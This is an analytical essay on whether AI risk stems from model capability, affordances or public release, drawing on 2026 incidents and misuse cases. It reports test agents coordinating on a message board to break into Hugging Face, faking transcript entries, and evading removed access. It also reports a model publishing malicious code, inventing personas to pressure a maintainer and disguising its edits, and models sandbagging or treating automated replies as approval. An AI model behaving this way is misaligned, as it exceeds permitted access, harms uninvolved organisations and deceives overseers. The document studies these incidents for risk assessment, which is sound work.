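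Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

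The message board therefore gave each agent the help of all the others. Some agents ran risky experiments that would probably ruin their own tests, so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have got as far alone, even with much more time. Anyone judging what an agent can reach has to include other agents that will act on its messages, just as they would include a person who might.

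### How much the investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

But OpenAI supplied all the data, set the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. It had also withdrawn the research model from use, so they could not question it or run experiments on it. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they mark.

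Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The attacking agents had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

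METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The numbers of agents and messages are therefore better supported than the account of the motive, which depends much more on interpreting the agents' reasoning. The basic facts of the break-in have the best support, because Hugging Face recovered its own evidence. Even on those facts, the two accounts aren't fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

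The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### A public model took part too

The research model acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which was taking the same test. Neither model had the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, the day after agents started the new message board and two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

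About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model did most of the original work, including the main break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of its attacks on another server, where Hugging Face's controls stopped them from going much further. Others copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset and read ten protected rows from another dataset.

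The figures don't show that the unreleased model was far more dangerous than the released one, because neither OpenAI nor the investigators say how many agents of each kind started the test. If 95 per cent of all the agents were running on the unreleased model, the two models were equally likely to join.

The models also differed in ways unrelated to their release. They were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. These traits are useful for research, but they also help an agent that is trying to cheat. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to find and use the message board, so any difference in the time each model had would also matter.

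GPT-5.6 Sol's launch did not make its test copies safer, because they still ran without the public version's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues think the public version's filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions, and OpenAI's later experiments with production instructions and safeguards support this view.

That does not support claim (b), that release adds no danger when affordances are held constant, because an investigation of OpenAI's test environment could not measure what customers might do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

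### Other cases from 2026

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real companies. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed because it left out a batch of transcripts.

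The table includes these four cases and two from OpenAI that were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

| Model | Release status at the time | Stage | What it could reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Unfinished version, not released | Hacking test | An outside organisation's system | Broke into that system |
| OpenAI experimental model, 13 May | Not released | Training | The internet, with permission, and an exposed Hugging Face login | Used the login to look for a missing file; no damage reported |
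| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Hacking test | The internet and a real company's systems | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated | Hacking test | The internet, including a public store of Python software | Published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems; stole a security company's credentials and used them to go further |
| Anthropic internal research model | Not released | Hacking test | The internet, where it scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
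| OpenAI internal model related to Astra, 19 July | Not released | Hacking test | OpenAI's own research systems and cloud credentials | Gained administrator control; may have exposed some internal systems to the internet |

Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already available to outside users when the tests took place. Both cases show that a model can do damage during a developer's tests, but they can't be counted as examples of harm before release. The early version of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model are clearer examples.

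In the three cases that Anthropic described in July, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude could reach the real internet without breaking through any barrier, while its operators thought the network was fictional.

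Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This seems fair for the internal research model, which stopped once it decided that its target was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company in four runs, recognised at some point in each that the system was real, and carried on.

Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing its harmful package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The package was public for about an hour. One of the systems that ran it belonged to a security company that checks new software for malware and had no connection with the test.

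Claude took the security company's credentials. Whether that was a mistake or misconduct matters a great deal to anyone trying to improve the models, but much less to the company. The incident matters to the argument about access and release mainly because a model in a test had a route to other people's computers.

### Whether these cases prove the danger is serious

A model can do harm before its developer releases it, as the research model at OpenAI did. One reliable example is enough to establish this, and this one does not depend on any disputed account of the model's motives.

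Claim (a), that an unreleased model can be seriously dangerous, is stronger than that. A sceptic could reply that the agents exposed some private data and gave several security teams two difficult weeks, which ordinary criminals do regularly. Nobody has reported physical harm or lasting damage to Hugging Face's services.

However, the agents had enough control of Hugging Face's systems to do much more damage. They had administrator-level access and had altered private source code at a company that supplies models and data to many developers. The damage stayed limited at least partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. An agent with a more destructive goal, or a person directing one, could have used the same access to do more harm.

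But there is no evidence that these agents would have tried to do anything worse. The attack is good evidence that an unreleased model can have the ability and access to cause serious harm, but weak evidence of an inclination to cause it.

Hacking tests may also not resemble ordinary work inside a company. Most of these cases come from tests in which developers removed safeguards and told a model to break into something. An agent that tidies up a company's code doesn't have the same instructions or the same reason to attack strangers. But in the events of May, agents working on spreadsheets and protein data also used other people's logins when they got stuck, though the consequences were trivial by comparison.

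### Why the cases can't be compared with harm after release

Comparing the harm done by unreleased and released models requires knowing how often each kind causes harm and how severe that harm is. Anthropic's first review found a rate of about one harmful run in 23,500, but it covered only tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed a case.

OpenAI's figures are even harder to turn into a rate. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Most of them joined after other agents had found a way in and asked for help, so they did not make 700 separate decisions. Without the message board, only a handful of agents might have attacked, or none.

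No matching figures exist for models used by the public. A released model may run far more often than a test model and with stronger safeguards, and some of its users will be trying to cause harm. A simple count of known incidents would not separate the effects of these differences.

It would also leave out the cases that nobody has disclosed. Hugging Face noticed its intruder but could not identify it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything until the company told them. People outside can often see the results of an attack, but usually only the developer has the records that connect the attack to a model under test.

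Even the description of the model came from its developer. OpenAI first said that a "pre-release" model had taken part, which suggested that it planned to release the model. A week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its full account more than a month after it happened.

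Both companies disclosed what they found and let outside researchers examine it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic eventually widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of this kind. But it began looking only after OpenAI's admission, six months after Anthropic's own first break-in. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, even if it has a duty to report, so the known cases are a minimum.

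## How much does risk change when only the model's set-up changes?

Risk can change a great deal. In early experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that giving a model the same software and instructions that OpenAI's customers get could cut the model's tendency to attack forbidden systems by more than 99%. But different models have also behaved very differently in the same set-up, so risk depends on the model too.

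The incidents of 2026 don't show how much of the risk came from the model and how much from its set-up, because each combined a particular model with a particular task, a route to other people's computers and missing safeguards. Telling them apart requires running one model in several set-ups and several models in one set-up. If danger depends almost entirely on what a model can reach, the risk should change much more with the set-up than with the model. People who think harm also requires ability and inclination expect both changes to matter.

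The choice of set-up can easily distort such a comparison. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges the criticism that researchers in earlier tests deliberately searched for situations where models misbehave. A high rate of misbehaviour in a situation chosen this way is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how strongly each of 12 features of a model's surroundings affects its unauthorised behaviour, and took precautions against such circular reasoning. OpenAI's comparison is more prone to this problem because its baseline resembles the set-up in which agents had already attacked another company.

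### The same model with a customer's set-up

After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models during evaluations with the production set-up of Codex, its coding product. Codex has its own harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) and standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the Codex set-up, the tendency to break into forbidden systems could drop to less than one per cent of the baseline.

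The production set-up can still leave many attacks. Suppose agents in the research set-up attacked in 40 of 100 runs (an invented figure). The production set-up would bring this below 4 in 1,000, but a company that started 10,000 agents might still see dozens of attacks. The July message board showed how quickly one agent's way in can become available to the rest.

OpenAI also tried "auto-review", a Codex mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks it or asks the user. On records of the Hugging Face attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The records can't show what the agents would have done after a block. They might have stopped, but these agents rarely gave up, so they might instead have looked for a route that the reviewer didn't check.

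OpenAI describes both results as preliminary. It produced them itself and has an interest in reassuring customers about its product. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, the comparison can't show which had the larger effect. OpenAI also credits the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the Codex harness in another, though the fall is about the same size in both.

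The result also fits the affordance view less well than it first appears. OpenAI describes new instructions and a new harness, but does not mention removing the model's connections to the systems it might attack. If the model could reach much the same things in both set-ups, the risk fell about a hundredfold while the model's affordances hardly changed. The model's inclination, which instructions can affect, must then have mattered a great deal.

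The experiment also bears on claim (c), that release raises the danger by more than other changes usually do. A hundredfold difference with no change in who can use the model suggests that changing the set-up could matter as much as release, at least for misaligned action. The experiment is much weaker evidence about misuse, because a malicious customer will try to get around the instructions that restrain a well-meaning customer's agent.

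### A larger computing budget

Computing power is an affordance, and OpenAI varied it more directly. It gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, to find the limits of its models' hacking skills. Some budgets were far larger than those in its public products. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board.

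A bigger computing budget may simply give an agent more opportunity to try improper approaches to a task after it has run out of proper ones. It does not necessarily make the model less scrupulous. Difficult tasks had a similar effect. The ExploitGym problems that no model had ever solved came up on the message board about 47 times as often per task as the others.

More computing power also makes agents more capable. AISI studied how much computing power testers should allow and found that raising the usual limits changed both the agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A safety test with a low limit can therefore underestimate what the same model could and would do for an operator who lets it run longer.

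### Different models in AISI's July test

A test in July 2026 provides some of the best evidence that the model itself matters, though AISI designed it to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

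On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team then found that in ten runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
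| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people will install. It proposed the code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

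Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, but models that all had internet access overstepped at different rates. Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent, and the other five models in none.

A gap as wide as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the difference between the models.

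The conditions may also have varied between models. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI's account does not break these runs down by model, so Mythos 5 may have received a disproportionate number of the faulty prompts. The mistake can't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

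The July figures therefore make it likely that the models differed, but they are a poor guide to how much.

### AISI's simulated attacks in September

AISI then built a simulation to watch for the same kind of attack without exposing anyone to it. It compared three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in stages that September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

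The simulation was not connected to the real internet, and AISI again turned off the hacking filters. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra then picked a piece of outside software and wrote harmful code for it. It used invented identities to submit harmless contributions and supportive comments until a simulated reviewer approved the code.

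This comparison is cleaner than July's because AISI designed the test to look for this behaviour. But GPT-5.5's score of zero for completed attacks could mean either that it held back or that it lacked the skill to fool the reviewer. AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, so the difference is not only in the final step.

When Astra was uncertain about what it could do, it often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A human supervisor who answered "no" might therefore have prevented more of Astra's attacks than of Sol's, but AISI could not test this with an automated reply.

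AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the agents to a list of local systems. Even then, Astra sometimes carried out a full attack on a simulated internet target. This is a useful check on OpenAI's hundredfold figure, because a clear written limit did not eliminate the behaviour in AISI's separate test.

The main weakness of the September test is that the models may have recognised the simulation and changed their behaviour. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better. AISI thinks Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation, but it did not measure how likely that is.

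### Why the safer model depends on the set-up

OpenAI's own tests make Astra look safer than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in an OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

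| Test | What it measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's September simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test of authorised targets | How often the model went beyond its target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding | Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | Baseline | About half the baseline |

These results don't contradict one another, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different things. But they mean that nobody can rank the two models from a single test. Astra may be more careful in the kinds of situation OpenAI checks and less careful in the one AISI built. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its warnings about these tests. One of those warnings is that finding no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

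How much risk a model adds therefore depends on its set-up, so an auditor can't measure the two separately and add the results. Replacing Sol with Astra might reduce the risk in a company's ordinary coding work but raise it in an open-ended hacking test. An assessment has to cover the model in the set-up where it will run, as Sharkey and colleagues did in recommending that auditors examine the whole AI system.

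### When ability creates affordances

The hardest objection to judging danger by access is that a capable model can obtain access nobody gave it. If it is good at finding weaknesses, it can use even a little access to gain much more. A list of its permissions would then understate the danger, and its ability would matter as much as its permissions.

A later AISI test shows how much models' reach can differ when they start with the same access. The test used Zero Energy, a range that simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. AISI did not deliberately build a route through the defences. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

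Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it could finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models could reach the research systems and Sol could not, at least in the runs AISI gave it, although none of the three models had permission to log in.

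The test had no security team to notice the intruders, the models' safeguards were off, and some standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results are still good evidence that the models differ in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a difference in the same direction on real software, where Astra discovered and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Even so, most of the medium and hard challenges were too hard for either model.

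At OpenAI, agents gained control of Artifactory, the company's package store, through a login they shared so that they could install software. In late June, one of them used the login to get a genuine token for renewing its access, and submitted it together with a forged administrator's token. Artifactory should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but a previously unknown flaw caused it to return a valid administrator's token.

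OpenAI took that access away in early July, but within days agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. Here an operator removed affordances from much the same models, and the models soon found others, though this was not a controlled experiment.

Agents have also used access that their operators overlooked. During training, an OpenAI agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page offered no way to do so. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used this to change the time directly. In an AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this. That knowledge could help an agent persuade the operator to give it more access.

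If A is the set of affordances an operator grants and C is the model's ability, the system's reach is r(A, C), which includes A and usually grows with C. Two models with the same A can therefore have very different reach, so someone who compares only their permissions can wrongly conclude that they are equally dangerous.

Defenders of the affordance view can reply that they always meant reachable affordances, which Sharkey and colleagues' category of reachable capabilities already allows for. On this reading, the agents at OpenAI were dangerous because they could get to Hugging Face regardless of their permissions, and their skill mattered because it enabled them to do so.

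This reply works, but it makes the affordance view harder to apply. Anyone with access to the operator's records can check a list of permissions before a model runs, whereas r(A, C) depends on how capable the model is and on flaws the operator hasn't found. Skill also affects what a model can do once it has access, so two agents with the same administrator password can do very different amounts of damage.

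### Finding out what a model can reach

An operator can estimate an upper limit on what a model could affect, without knowing its ability, by tracing everything that connects to its machine, directly or through other systems and people. A model on a computer that has no outside connection and that nobody consults can affect very little, however capable it is. But useful agents need connections, and one is often enough to raise the limit enormously. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. The models' permissions let them install software, which was the lower limit on what they could do. The upper limit, set by the chain of connections, included most of the world's public websites. Only the models' skill determined how far they got between these limits.

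Testers can measure that by letting the model try, but a failure is weaker evidence than a success. The model might have succeeded with a larger computing budget, better tools or a person guiding it. AISI says each of these could improve the Zero Energy results. The model might also have failed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, though this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

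Testing can create the danger it is meant to measure, as it did at OpenAI in July. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench provides a safer way to test whether agents can break out, using a standard set of sandboxes. But an artificial sandbox may not contain the unknown flaws of a real one. Testers could not have included the weakness in Artifactory, for example, until a person or a model had found it.

Even expert testers can be wrong about the access they have granted. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped review Zero Energy's security, but a misconfigured router still let agents make their connections appear to come from inside the simulated company. The agents therefore began with better access than AISI intended. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. In such cases, a list of permissions would not show everything the model can reach.

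The answer also changes as models improve. AISI considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough. It now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. The next version of Zero Energy will start agents from two positions, one outside the company's network and one inside. Running the same model from both would directly measure how much difference access to the internal network makes, which OpenAI's comparison of instructions could not do.

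## How does public release multiply harm?

Public release multiplies harm mainly by letting strangers use a model that only staff could use before. Some of them want to do harm, and others do it because the product makes it easy. In early January 2026, for example, users of xAI's public chatbot, Grok, had it post millions of sexualised images, many of them altered photographs of real people.

The case for claim (c), that release is the main multiplier of harm, rests on this kind of scale.

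### Why misuse grows so quickly

Release opens a model to people outside the company that built it, including many the company would not knowingly hire. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse by suspected state-backed hackers, criminals, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and lone activists. Some attackers don't need their own account. One group stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

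Each of these people can also repeat a harmful act with almost no effort. Someone who has found a request that works can send it again with another photograph, whereas a forger working by hand has to work on every picture.

Release also increases the number of people looking for ways around the safeguards. Suppose a certain kind of request gets past a filter once in 100,000 tries (an invented figure). Fifty testers who make 1,000 attempts each will probably miss it. A million customers who make ten attempts each will get through about 100 times, and any one of those who succeed can post the method online. The Guardian reported that Grok users coached one another on how to word their requests.

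Customers also connect the model to tools and systems that its developer never tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on their instructions, tools and connections to other systems. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

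The developer of a hosted product can watch for misuse, ban accounts and improve the filters for everyone at once, but it can do none of this for a model that people run on their own computers. Those users can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for a purpose the developer forbids, and keep their copies whatever the developer later decides.

These effects multiply. If release brings in ten times as many people who want to do harm, each targets ten times as many victims, and shared tricks double the success rate, then harm rises 200-fold. Giving more tools to a model that a few hundred employees use is unlikely to increase misuse that much.

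But the tools and safeguards that come with a released model may explain more of the harm than the release does. These differ a good deal among the known cases.

### The images made with Grok

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

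To estimate how many of the images were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models. One picked out images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000.

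The Center's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted people in underwear or swimwear, and its definition applied whether or not they were real or had consented. In a smaller study that did consider these factors, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Grok may not have produced all of the requested images, though.

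Grok was already public before Musk's post, so release alone can't explain a fourteen-fold rise in nine days. The publicity brought in users, and the image tool had few safeguards to stop them. Posting straight to X also gave each picture an audience, which could include the woman in it.

On 8 January, X limited the account's image-making to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Fewer people could use the same model and tool, so the drop is evidence against claim (b), that release status adds nothing once affordances are fixed. The evidence is imperfect because paying users are easier to identify and the craze may already have been fading.

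X then barred the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after that, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app continued to undress real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

xAI could therefore have prevented much of the harm without withdrawing Grok, and weak safeguards probably deserve most of the blame. But the same weak safeguards on a model that only xAI's staff could use would not have led to millions of images. Release supplied the users, and the safeguards failed to stop them.

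### Image models that anyone can retrain

People who download an image model can retrain it to generate pictures of a particular person. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can require as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, identified almost 35,000 image-model variants that imitated real people. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. To find them, the researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They also examined 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled by hand those that imitated real people. In a closer study of about 2,000 of the identified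 variants, 96 per cent imitated women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm because some people may never use a variant they download, while others may make thousands of pictures with it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. They also could not count variants shared privately.

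If release means publishing the weights, it explains more of the harm here than in Grok's case. Hosted image models often have filters that make such pictures harder to produce, but people can run a downloaded model without them. Hawkins and colleagues found that people began making these variants at a faster rate after Flux was released in August 2024, though better and cheaper retraining methods were spreading at about the same time.

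People downloaded each variant from the sharing sites more than 400 times on average, so one person's 15 minutes of work could serve hundreds of others. The variants broke the sites' rules. Stricter enforcement could have reduced the downloads, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people already had.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its public coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

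Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. They got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Most of the tools they connected to Claude were ordinary open-source security programs.

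Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but not what it did with other models. The 80 to 90 per cent figure describes how the group divided the work, and does not mean that it could have done only a tenth as much without AI.

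Release mattered here because it gave one capable group access to a model that it would otherwise have had to steal. The campaign also depended on safeguards that a false story could defeat and on software that let Claude act on other people's networks, but it did not require many users.

The software seems to have mattered most. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over a year. The spying group received the highest possible risk score, 100, although dozens of medium-risk users had used a comparable range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group had set up Claude to carry out one stage of an attack after another. Having an agent was not enough to raise the risk, since the four-fifths of accounts that had used Claude Code were no riskier than those that used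 only the chat interface. These findings support the affordance view, though the score measures how much an account worries Anthropic, not how much damage its user did.

The tools made the original campaign possible, but public release let others copy it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download software reproducing much of it. One criminal took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

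It is less certain how quickly the danger is growing. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56 per cent in the second. However, they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking through its more capable Fable and Mythos models. It credits the models' safeguards, but limits on who could use Mythos may also have helped, and investigators could have missed some cases.

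### How much would have happened anyway?

Counting harmful uses overstates the effect of release if people would have done the same harm by other means. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Their framework is for open-weight models, which they compare with closed models or older technology.

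*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The table applies them to the image-model variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

| Step | Applied to variants that imitate real people |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Someone wants sexual pictures of a particular person who hasn't agreed to them |
| Find the existing risk | People already made such pictures with Photoshop, and deepfake websites had large audiences |
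| Find the existing defences | Filters on hosted models, the rules of sharing sites and some laws against distributing the pictures |
| Give evidence of the added risk | Almost 35,000 variants and nearly 15 million downloads; a new variant can take 15 minutes to make |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against | Users can avoid filters on their own computers, and sites can't delete downloaded copies |
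| State the uncertainty | Nobody knows how many pictures people made, or how many they would have made with other tools |

The variants clearly add some risk over Photoshop, because they let people without any skill make convincing pictures quickly. It is less clear how much risk they add over closed models. For about two weeks in January 2026, Grok would make sexualised pictures of a real person from one photograph, with no retraining. An open-weight model adds less risk when a closed model with weak safeguards can do nearly the same thing.

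How much risk Grok adds also depends on what it is compared with. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of such images on the network goes well beyond Grok. Still, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok's users made far more images than that in nine days. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, and many of Grok's images were milder, but the difference is too large for existing tools to explain all of it.

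For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much risk open-weight models add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. It also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, because people may later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

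Assessing releases by their marginal risk can also make a long series of them look safer than it is. If assessors compare each new model only with last month's, every release may seem to add very little risk, even though the models have become far more dangerous over two years.

### A trial with laboratory novices

A randomised trial can measure marginal risk more directly, by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind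 and OpenAI.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

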